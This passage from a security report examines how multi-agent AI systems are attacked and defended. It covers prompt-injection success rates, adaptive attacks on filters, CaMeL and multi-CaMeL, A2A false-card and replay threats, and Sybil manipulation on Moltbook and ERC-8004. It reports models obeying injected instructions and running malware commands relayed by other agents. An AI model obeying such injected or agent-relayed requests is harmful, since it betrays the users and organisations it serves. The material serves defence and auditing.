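Paul and Nandy tested models from 2024, and newer ones resist injection much better. In a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. A team rebuilding the six-agent system today could reasonably expect a baseline well below 31.2%.

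The choice of payloads probably biases the comparison in favour of the defences. The team revised its payloads to get past the system prompts, then used a fixed set to test the defences. The attacks were therefore designed to beat the baseline, but not the signing, cleaning, role limits and monitoring. Some of the improvement from 31.2% to 4.2% may come from this difference. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers could do better, but argue that getting past signatures and access controls would take more effort than rewording a prompt.

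In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Some attacks used a language model to propose and revise payloads, some used an attacking model trained by trial and error, and others came from more than 500 people in an online competition. The original evaluations of most defences found attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

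Four of the 12 defences were filters that try to recognise malicious text, much like the classifier in Paul and Nandy's cleaning defence. Three of them let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%, compared with only 28.0% in the AutoDojo test. The two tests used different agents, and Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacker the filter's confidence score.

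Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary business notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would block a lot of legitimate messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the 9.5% that Paul and Nandy measured for cleaning is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who studies the filter first.

These results may still be relevant, even though models have improved so much. Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and Dziemian (2026) reports that none of the models was immune. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that by the autumn of 2026, attacks carried over from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.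 Their own test at Google DeepMind suggests that part of this improvement is specific to known attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues set 16 cooperating agents to attack each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of the scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood the attacks in 1%. These figures may exaggerate the danger to a real product because the researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, and because the attacker's goal was an unrelated and usually harmless tool call, which a model may be less likely to refuse than theft.

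The same experiment shows how a rule-of-three bound can mislead. When the weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in all 100 scenarios through 150 attempts. An auditor with only that result could have put the share of breakable scenarios below 3%. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attacks, it broke 13 of the scenarios. The evidence field of a traceability record should therefore also name the attacking model and its budget, and the owner of the mitigation should repeat the test when a stronger attacker becomes available. Human testers should take part too. Nasr and colleagues gave a subset of cases to both people and the automated search. The people collectively broke every scenario, while the search broke 69%.

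### Separating instructions from data

Some systems are designed on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow injected text, and they limit what the model can do when that happens. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program of tool calls. The quarantined model extracts data from untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against security policies.

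If an employee asks the payment agent to pay invoice 4471, the planning model writes the steps before anything opens the invoice, so an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a second payment. The instruction can still corrupt the data, for instance by making the quarantined model extract the wrong account number. A policy such as the payee check has to catch that error.

On AgentDojo, a common benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as much text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) collected these figures in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* and note that no injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model.

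CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that a system of several CaMeL agents is not necessarily secure. They built one with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the text as untrusted. But the orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treats requests as trusted, and the notification agent sent the email.

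Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Message signing would not stop it, because a signature on the orchestrator's request would have been valid. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of values. Only the instruction reaches the receiving agent's planning model, and the interpreter is meant to reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Paul and Nandy's provenance records could support a similar rule if the receiving agents acted on them.

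Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the design on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks per model and configuration.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

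With no successful attacks in 949 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate, and the formula that Peters-Gill and colleagues used gives 0.4%. Both assume independent tests, but the 949 cases are combinations of 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals. If only the 35 goals count as independent, the bound is nearer 9%. The attacks were also fixed, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading that result as general immunity.

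The better argument for multi-CaMeL is that its interpreter only has to track where text came from, not recognise an attack as a filter must, so rewording the attack should not help. An auditor should therefore spend more time on the interpreter than on the benchmark. A known flaw, inherited from CaMeL, is that the interpreter can miss an indirect dependency and label a value as trusted when untrusted data influenced it. The labels can also be wrong from the start. A user might paste an attacker's text into a request, and in the deployed form of FIDES, a related design, a value with a forgotten label counts as trusted, as Narisetty and colleagues point out.

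Adaptive tests of such designs are still scarce. Narisetty and colleagues ran one on Progent, which had already held up in the AutoDojo test. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the test used one small model and one attack template, so a more determined attacker might still get through.

Task success also matters to a company choosing between designs. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 0.85 points for those two. Most of the failures occurred because the plan was fixed before the agents had seen the data. A financial analyst who finds a restated figure in a filing will look up the old one, but a CaMeL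 agent can do this only if its program allowed for it.

The guarantee for multi-CaMeL covers agents arranged in a tree, where each one takes requests from a single parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory to future work, so the guarantee does not cover the research agent's false note about bank details in the purchasing system. Benchmarks are little help with such delayed attacks. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that covers attacks persisting from one session to the next. The company could apply the same principle by labelling every note with its source website or document and refusing payments that depend on a note from an outside source.

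## Agents from other organisations: the A2A protocol

The defences in the six-agent financial system work only if somebody controls all six agents. The purchasing company doesn't control a supplier's sales agent, so it can't restrict that agent's tools, clean its inputs or read its system prompt.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents with different owners find each other and exchange tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched it in April 2025 and then donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps.

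### From a card to a finished task

Suppose the research agent needs a quote for 40 chairs from a supplier it has never dealt with. It first fetches the supplier's agent card, a public file that lists the sales agent's name, owner, skills, web addresses and accepted types of credential. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* reserves a fixed location for the card on the supplier's domain. A client (the agent making the request) can also find cards in a catalogue or have the address set by hand. The client uses the first listed connection it supports and, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, stops if none matches.

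The company gets its credentials outside the protocol, perhaps as an access token that the supplier issues with a new account. The research agent attaches the token to every request. When it sends a message, the sales agent either answers directly or opens a task with an ID that the supplier's server generates. The task has a state, such as working, completed or rejected. If the sales agent needs the colour of the chairs, it sets the state to "input required" and sends a question. The sales agent returns the quote as a file or structured data attached to the task.

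Neither agent can see the other's memory, plans or tools. Companies would be unlikely to connect their agents without this privacy, but it also prevents the buyer from inspecting how the sales agent arrived at its price.

### What the specification requires

The specification marks each rule with "must", "should" (follow it unless there is a good reason not to) or "may". These are the main protections at each level.

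| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| Must | Encrypt traffic in production; authenticate every request; check authorisation on every operation; show callers only the tasks they are allowed to see; validate input |
| Should | Check the server's certificate; verify at least one signature before trusting a card; limit the rate of requests; log security events |
| May | Sign agent cards; detect duplicate messages |

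Most of the mandatory rules protect the server from its clients. The purchasing company is usually the client, and apart from encryption, its protections against a false supplier are recommended or optional. A server must authenticate requests according to the requirements it declares, so a server that declares none could apparently accept requests from anyone and still comply.

### Four attacks and who must stop them

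The Cloud Security Alliance published *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) in the month A2A launched. The paper applies MAESTRO, the seven-layer method that OWASP used for the expense-claims system. It gives mitigations for each threat but no owners, so the last column of the table below assigns each mitigation to whoever controls the part that has to change.

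| Threat | Mitigation | Status in version 1.0 | Who must build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False agent card | Signed cards, checked against keys the client already trusts | Signing optional; checking recommended | Protocol designer: the signature format (done). Platform: functions for signing and checking. Deploying organisation: the list of trusted keys |
| Impersonated server | Certificate checks, and a list of partners' real addresses | Encryption required; certificate check recommended | Platform: checks that are on by default. Deploying organisation: the list of addresses |
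| Replayed or altered task | Signed, dated messages and refusal of duplicates | Encryption required; duplicate detection optional | Protocol designer: a standard message signature. Platform: duplicate detection. Organisation receiving the task: one order per order number |
| Authenticated partner that lies | Narrow permissions and independent checks | Authorisation checks required, but each implementer writes the rules | Deploying organisation |

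CoSAI requires a single accountable party, so a team should give each piece of work its own traceability record rather than list three names in one cell.

*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes two forms of the **false card** attack that have come up in work on A2A. In one, the attacker copies a trusted supplier's card and changes only the web address. In the other, the attacker injects an instruction into the card's description, which the client's model reads when it chooses a supplier.

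Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card. The signer puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and signs the result. The client puts the card it receives into the same form and checks the signature, which fails if the address has been changed.

An attacker can get around this by signing the false card with their own key. The specification lets a client fetch the public key from an address given in the signature, so the attacker can supply both the signature and the key used to check it. The check then succeeds, but it proves only that the card's author signed it. The company therefore needs to get the supplier's key independently of the card. The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement says signed cards verify identity. Ghumare, writing for the same foundation, makes the narrower claim that signing protects the card's integrity, and says the client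 has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

The attacker could also delete the signature. One passage of the specification recommends verifying signatures "when present", and a client that follows only that passage will accept the unsigned card. Developers may also not have turned on signature verification. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing and verification are independent and both opt-in, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

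Huang and Habler list ten mitigations for server impersonation, from certificates on both sides of the connection to decoy servers that attract attackers. An ordinary web certificate shows that a server controls a domain name, so it does not protect against a lookalike domain, for which an attacker can get a valid certificate.

A trusted registry of agents and a public log of cards, two of the ten mitigations, would help here. Somebody would have to run them for everyone, and A2A still has no standard registry. In the meantime, the purchasing company can add each supplier's domain and signing key to its existing supplier list. The clerk who phones a supplier to confirm its bank account can confirm both in the same call.

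An attacker may replay or alter a task sent between agents. Encryption keeps an attacker on the network from changing an order for 40 chairs to 400, but it doesn't protect the order wherever the message is decrypted, such as at a gateway that inspects traffic before passing it on. Huang and Habler recommend signing every message, which the A2A specification's security rules do not require.

They mention replay only in passing, as a reason to include the time in signatures. Version 1.0 allows but does not require agents to recognise duplicates by their message ID. An attacker with a copy of a valid order and a token that still works could therefore submit the order again. This can also happen by accident. If the supplier's reply gets lost and the purchasing system retries, 80 chairs may arrive. Unless a signature covers the message ID, checking it stops only exact copies, because anyone who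 can alter the message can also change its ID.

The supplier's server has to catch the duplicate order, so the purchasing company can't build this mitigation itself. But it can put a unique number on each order, require the supplier by contract to fulfil each numbered order only once, and have its own payment code refuse a second invoice for the same number.

Huang and Habler's closest entry to the **lying partner** threat concerns a compromised agent that attacks the agents it talks to. They propose secure communication, reputation systems and isolation. Secure communication doesn't stop an agent with valid credentials from lying. Reputation systems may expose a supplier that cheats repeatedly, but one party can use many identities to fake a good record. Isolation is the most dependable of the three because it limits the damage even if no one notices the lie.

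### Why authentication does not establish honesty

Authentication, like a signature on a message, shows who sent a claim but not whether it is true. A genuine supplier may have its own reasons to mislead the buyer. For example, its agent may persuade the buyer to reveal a budget and then quote just under it. An honest supplier's agent may also make false claims because it has read an injected instruction.

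The agent card does not help either, because the supplier writes it. Each skill on the card is only a name, a description, some tags and some examples.

The danger is greater if models tend to do what other agents ask. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested in three ways whether language models would run a command to install malware that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. In the direct test, the model received the text of an infected document and was free to run the command if it judged the command safe. In the second test, the agent retrieved a document with the command hidden in white text on a white background. In the third, an agent read the infected document and passed the request to another agent, which could use the computer's command line.

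The study exists in two versions with very different results.

| Route | First version (17 models) | Revised version (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 7 (41.2%) | 17 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned document | 9 (52.9%) | 15 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | 14 (82.4%) | 18 (100%) |

The well-known figures of 82.4% for requests from another agent and 41.2% for the direct route are percentages of models, not of attempts, so they don't measure how often a given model obeys. The detailed results list 14 and 7 models respectively, but a summary table in the same version gives only 6 for the direct route.

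Ten models in the first version refused the direct request, but eight of them carried out the same command for another agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the direct request and refused the other agent. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents, but some of it may come from the instructions, which also differed. In the direct test, the model was asked to assess whether anything in the text looked malicious. In the two-agent test, the second agent was told in its system prompt that other agents would call on it to complete operations.

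The revised version gives less support to the idea that models are far more likely to comply with requests from agents than from people. The researchers tried six prompts on each route, with up to three runs each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. By that standard, almost every model was vulnerable on every route, and the gap between direct requests and requests from agents shrank from seven models to one. Results for single prompts still show a smaller difference. The most effective prompt worked on all 18 models when an agent passed it on. Its average success rate across the three routes was 85.2%, which implies an average of about 78% on the other two.

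All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Attacks on newer models rarely succeeded in the multi-agent test by Peters-Gill and colleagues. But those attacks had other goals and did not adapt to the model, so the results don't show how a newer model would respond to a persistent and plausible supplier.

The revised version also includes a small experiment on limiting tools, with three models. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool built around ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds. When another agent sent the malicious request, all three models passed only the computer's address to the tool, and the attack failed. On the other two routes, the models passed the address with the attacker's command attached, and the tool ran both. With a tool built around find, a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the attack succeeded on all three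 models even when the request came from an agent. An auditor therefore has to check everything a tool can be made to do, because one that sounds harmless on a permission list, such as "file search", may also be able to launch other programs.

### Limited delegation and permissions for one task

A2A requires servers to check authorisation but leaves the rules to each implementer. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a guidance page, suggests controlling access to each skill separately, so that a token might let a client request quotes but not place orders. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* adds that an agent must enforce authorisation before it takes a sensitive action through a database or tool. Ordinary code outside the model should do this, given how the models above behaved when they had to judge requests themselves.

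Permission for a skill is still broad, because a token for "place orders" covers any order, of any size, until it expires. Permission for a single task could cover one order from one supplier, up to 9,000 euros, until Friday. This is Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy again, and it works even if nobody detects a lie. If the sales agent misuses the token, or somebody steals it, the company can lose at most one order.

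Each handover should narrow these permissions, as in CoSAI's Risk Map. If the sales agent hands the delivery to a courier's agent, the courier needs an address and a time slot, but not the price or the right to change the order. Huang and Habler include abuse of delegated authority among their threats, but their mitigations are just three short phrases: user consent, detailed auditing and strict token validation.

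Version 1.0 does let an agent ask for permission partway through a task. If the courier's agent needs approval to enter the company's warehouse, for example, it sets its task to "authorisation required" and explains why. The sales agent can't grant this, so it pauses its own task in the same way and passes the request back to the purchasing system, where a person decides. The specification recommends then sending the credential straight to the courier's agent over a secure channel, because every agent in the chain could read it if it were passed back through the messages.

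A2A does not define what such an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), which promotes an identity service for agents, quotes a newer draft of the specification that says so and leaves the meaning of an approval to the implementer, the credential issuer or a protocol extension. The draft also forbids agents to treat the pause itself as permission, or to assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages.

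The approval step has a further weakness because the person reads an explanation that comes from the courier's agent through the sales agent, and either agent could misdescribe the request. The approval screen should instead show what the credential will permit, in text generated by the company's own software.

Narrow permissions limit what a dishonest partner can do, but checking whether it delivered the chairs requires evidence from a source the partner does not control. A traceability record for this threat could read as follows.

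| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A supplier's authenticated agent reports a delivery that never took place |
| Mitigation | Payment code releases money only after warehouse staff have recorded the goods against the order number. No agent can write to the warehouse record |
| Build phase | Design, since payments must wait for the warehouse; checked in integration and testing |
| Accountable owner | Head of purchasing systems |
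| Evidence | A test supplier with valid credentials that reports a false delivery, sends a second invoice and asks for early payment; the test bank's ledger afterwards |
| Residual risk | Faults that staff can't see on arrival, such as a chair that breaks after a month; a dishonest employee in the warehouse |

Checks like this work only for claims that somebody can verify. The company can count chairs, but it may have no independent way to confirm a supplier's promise that spare parts will be available in ten years.

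### What a conformance test can show

A conformance test checks whether software follows the specification. Ghumare describes an inspector that displays an agent's raw messages beside a validation report, and a kit that tests whether implementations in different programming languages work together. In Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released*, the SDK's developers report that it conforms to both version 1.0 and the older 0.3 over all three of A2A's transport methods.

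Such a test can show that an agent produces a well-formed card, returns the right errors and rejects requests without credentials. With two test accounts, it can also check that one customer can't read another's tasks. These checks are useful because a server that fails them is unsafe with any partner.

A pass is weaker evidence about optional features, because an agent that never signs its card and ignores duplicate messages can still conform fully. Lumar's automated card checker reports a malformed signature as a serious fault but accepts a card with no signature. *A2A agent card*, the tool's documentation, states that its security checks do not attempt an authenticated transaction. A result for the Java software also does not apply to an agent that a company builds with it, because the company chooses the permissions, the trusted keys and the optional checks.

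No conformance test can show that a partner is honest. A sales agent that gives false stock figures in correctly formatted messages, over an encrypted connection and with a valid token, would probably pass every test.

An auditor of the purchasing system would also have to test the company's own configuration. The auditor could offer the research agent a card with its signature removed, then one signed with an unknown key, and confirm that it rejects both. The auditor could also try to use a token issued for one order on a second order. Testing for duplicates requires the supplier's cooperation, because the auditor has to send the same test order twice and ask the supplier how many chairs its system has scheduled for shipment.

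## Sybil identities: Moltbook and the cost of an account

A valid token or a signed agent card shows that a supplier's agent holds a particular key, but not how many other keys the supplier holds. This matters whenever a system relies on how many different people or organisations are involved, as the research agent does when it assumes that thirty favourable reviews came from thirty satisfied customers.

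The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can always pass for several, except under conditions no large system could realistically meet.

### Why strangers can't prove they are separate

In Douceur's model, computers get information about each other only through messages. Some follow the rules, and the rest can do anything their resources allow. The other assumptions favour the defenders: every message arrives, and nobody can jam the network or break the cryptography. An attack that works under these conditions should also work on the real internet.

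With no authority to ask, a computer can only test a stranger itself or rely on other members to vouch for it. A test has to be something that one computer could not do alone in the role of two, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. This has two weaknesses:

- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest legitimate member. An attacker with 50 times that member's resources can therefore pass as 50 members.
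- Everyone has to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker solves one puzzle, frees the computer and solves the next, and can create any number of identities.

Vouching is no better. Suppose a system admits anyone whom ten existing members vouch for. An attacker who gets ten identities past the test can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one weak computer can present a new identity to each group of ten, gaining 100 identities from 1,000 honest members.

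The result doesn't apply where an authority exists, and Douceur pointed out that many systems rely on one implicitly. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisation that allocates the addresses. A change in how that organisation works could undermine the system's security without anyone noticing.

### Seven honest agents

False identities are especially damaging to systems that rely on redundancy for protection. Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting a group to agree on one answer when some members may lie, and may tell different lies to different members. The classical solution tolerates f faulty members among n only if n is at least 3f + 1.

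The rough reason is that a member can't wait for all n answers, because the f faulty members may never reply, so it has to decide after n − f. Up to f of those answers may be lies, which could leave only n − 2f honest ones. The honest answers are certain to outnumber the lies only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

Seven honest agents can therefore tolerate three false ones, since f = 3 requires at least ten members. A fourth false agent brings the group to eleven members, but f = 4 requires thirteen. The attacker only has to open another account to add a false agent, and the defenders must then find two more honest ones.

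A limit on how many dishonest members a system can tolerate holds only if each member is counted once. If every dishonest party can hold ten identities, a system that tolerates a third of its identities being false can tolerate only about one dishonest party in thirty, by Douceur's formula.

### 1.5 million agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that launched on 27 January 2026. It works like Reddit. Agents post in communities, comment, vote posts up or down and collect a score called karma. Four days after the launch, the cloud security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

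The average number of agents per owner is uncertain. The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All* reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz had registered about 500,000 of the agents himself, which Wiz's report does not mention. Without them, the average is about 59. The 17,000 owners are also unverified accounts, so the number of people could be lower. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected the site's posts and comments, found 175,036 distinct agents, about 12% of the number Wiz reported, so many of the agents probably never posted or commented.

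Wiz describes the limits on registration slightly differently in two passages, one mentioning a simple loop and "no rate limiting" and the other "limited guardrails". Any limit was evidently too weak to stop one person from registering half a million accounts. Moltbook also could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a script.

Moltbook's team closed the database to outsiders within about three hours of Wiz's first message. The fixes blocked outside access to agents' keys, owners' email addresses, private messages and votes, and stopped outsiders from editing posts. None of the fixes in Wiz's timeline addressed account registration.

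In early February, Moltbook added a test for agents (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). According to a copy of the site's instructions in skills.cat's *moltbook bot*, an agent may have to solve a maths problem before its post becomes visible, though trusted agents can skip this step. This might stop a crude script, but one language model can solve the problems for a thousand accounts in turn. This kind of defence fails Douceur's requirement that everyone take the test at once.

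### What extra accounts buy

Six owners with 88 agents each have 528 votes on a post, enough to outvote 500 owners with one agent each. Nagli's 500,000 accounts were about a third of Moltbook's total, the share at which Byzantine agreement fails. Moltbook did not use Byzantine agreement, but in a network of agents that did, one security researcher with that share of the accounts could have made agreement fail.

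*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of 405,707 comments, with a 12-second timing gap that suggested a single operation. In *Agents in the Wild* (2026), 55.5% of 137,485 posts mentioned cryptocurrency, and some of these came from coordinated clusters of accounts. The cryptocurrency posts got lower scores than others, so voting offered some protection, but the researchers judged it too weak for the scale of the manipulation.

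An attacker could also use other people's accounts. The exposed database contained every agent's key, including the key of an agent with 502,223 karma, so anyone who found it could have posted under an established name. *When Agents Talk* describes a post that urged agents to immediately run three upvote commands with their own keys, which would produce votes from accounts with different owners.

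*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better measurements of the effect on reputation. It studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January until 13 May. The standard bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a new wallet. The researchers traced the first payment into each reviewer's wallet and flagged groups of reviewers whose funds came from the same source.

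| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from them | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

These percentages depend on the assumption that wallets with the same funder have the same controller. People who bought their first coins through the same exchange could be mistaken for one group, and a careful attacker would avoid this link by funding each wallet separately. Xiong and colleagues found other signs of automation, including groups that worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and labels.

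The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which makes manipulation cheap. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m on a scale to 100, the number of perfect ratings needed to lift the average to a threshold t is

k = n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which would cost under three cents on Base. The median agent needs only one. The registry also accepts ratings far above 100, so a single inflated rating can outweigh any number of honest ones.

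Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed average instead. A median resists a single extreme value, but eleven false ratings still outweigh ten honest ones, and they also cost about three cents on Base. A better average therefore helps only if something else limits the number of accounts. Xiong and colleagues also propose capping each controlling party's influence.

### Five ways to make identities scarce

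The owners in this table assume that one company runs the platform.

| Mitigation | Cost to honest users | Accountable owner | Build phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified person or firm behind every agent | Loss of anonymity; exclusion of people without accepted documents | Head of identity | Design |
| A deposit for each account | Money tied up, which is hardest on small participants | Head of payments | Design, including the rules for forfeiting it |
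| A limit on the rate of registration | Delays, especially for people who share a network address | Head of platform engineering | Development; tested again at every release |
| More weight for accounts with a good history | Little influence for newcomers | Head of ranking | Design; adjusted in operation |
| Detection of coordinated accounts | Monitoring of behaviour and payments; false accusations | Head of platform security | Integration and testing, to set thresholds; then operation |

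Verified identity addresses the problem most directly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, proposes giving each person at most one root credential and visibly binding every agent to the person behind it. A reputation system could then disregard a hundred endorsements that all lead back to one owner.

An authority has to make sure that nobody gets two root credentials, which *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says requires a manual or in-person check. It also has to find and revoke stolen credentials. Firms are harder to hold to one credential than people are, because one person can register several companies. Verification also adds a privacy risk. Moltbook's database exposed 35,000 email addresses, and if the site had verified the agents' owners, it might have exposed their passports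 as well. Visible binding would also let a chair supplier see that three agents asking for quotes belong to the same buyer.

Deposits make each identity cost money. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), a study of networks whose members pay each other in tokens, suggests that even a modest cost will often deter people from creating extra identities. But the incentive to create them in those networks was a larger share of the work, and a supplier who wants a 9,000-euro order has more to gain. At 5 euros per account, thirty false reviewers would cost the supplier 150 euros. If the deposit is refundable, they would cost almost nothing unless somebody catches them.

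Xiong and colleagues propose making the cost of influence rise with the value at stake and tying each rating to a payment or a completed task. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of either. A supplier could still get around the rating requirement by buying from itself through a second wallet, losing only the transaction fee.

**Rate limits** take little effort to add and stop the largest abuses. At ten registrations a day per network address, creating Nagli's half a million accounts from one address would have taken about 137 years. Creating the thirty false reviewers would take only three days, though, and an attacker can rent more addresses.

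**Weighting by history** gives new accounts almost no influence, so an attacker has to prepare accounts months ahead, buy old ones or steal them. It also protects whoever arrived first. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with a good reputation attract more business, which brings them more reputation, regardless of the quality of their work. On ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it.

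**Detection** requires nothing from honest users in advance, but it usually comes after the votes have counted. The 12-second gap on Moltbook was easy to spot, and a random delay would have hidden it. A platform that relies on detection needs a way to recalculate scores and an appeal process for owners it wrongly flags.

Rate limits combined with weighting votes by account history would be a reasonable minimum for a discussion site where little is at stake. A system where votes release money probably needs verified identity.

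On an open network, there may be no company responsible for any of these measures. Reid and colleagues assign most of them to public infrastructure that does not yet exist at scale, and advise organisations to treat unknown agents as untrusted and limit their exposure to them. The purchasing company can't fix a review site, but its head of purchasing systems can be responsible for a rule, set at the design stage, that no supplier gets onto the shortlist because of how many reviews it has.

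### The proposals from CoSAI and NIST

CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes that every agent have its own identity, separate from those of its users, with short-lived credentials and an entry in a registry that names its owner. For more sensitive work, software would also check that the agent is running the approved code and model. An agent acting for someone would carry a token that identifies both the agent and that person, so that logs show who delegated what to whom.

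CoSAI recommends a separate identity for each running copy of an agent. This is a good design for an employer that needs to know what its own agents did, but it was not designed for counting how many separate outside parties are present. An honest firm may have thousands of valid identities at once, and a system that counts votes by identity would give it thousands of votes.

The identity check is also stricter for riskier agents. Low-risk agents only need to state who they are, while higher-risk ones need credentials from a trusted party. An agent that only writes reviews might well count as low-risk because it handles no money or private data, even though its reviews influence what other agents buy.

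CoSAI describes two approaches for agents from outside an organisation: a registry of agents enrolled in advance, and a signed, short-lived credential that the agent presents with each request. Unknown agents should get restricted access, such as read-only permission. CoSAI names ERC-8004 as an example of a registry and says registries suit closed ecosystems with strong onboarding. But anyone can register on ERC-8004, and most of its reviewers appear to be Sybils. A CoSAI group is also working on *Agent Credentials*, a proposed common way to present claims about an agent's identity, abilities and security.

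NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The first effort would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover most Sybil attacks. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published a summary of the responses, but the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still lists the project description as a future step.

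NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, by two of the same researchers, argues that each agent needs credentials bound to the person or system operating it. The researchers think this is achievable inside companies with current standards. Consumers' agents are harder, because a business has little control over them and may not be able to tell whether a login comes from a person or from an agent using that person's password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is in the early stages of developing agent credentials that are bound to the agents' users.

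### Auditing identities

An auditor can establish that a credential was validly issued by checking that the signature matches the issuer's key, that the credential has not expired or been revoked, and that the issuer's files show the document somebody checked. The auditor can also test the process by running a registration loop and counting the accounts it creates, or by trying to enrol twice with the same passport. To test revocation, the auditor can revoke one owner's credential and see whether all of that owner's agents lose their votes.

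Evidence such as a common funder or matching timing can suggest that two accounts have the same controller, but finding no such evidence doesn't show that their controllers are independent, because a careful attacker may have avoided leaving any.

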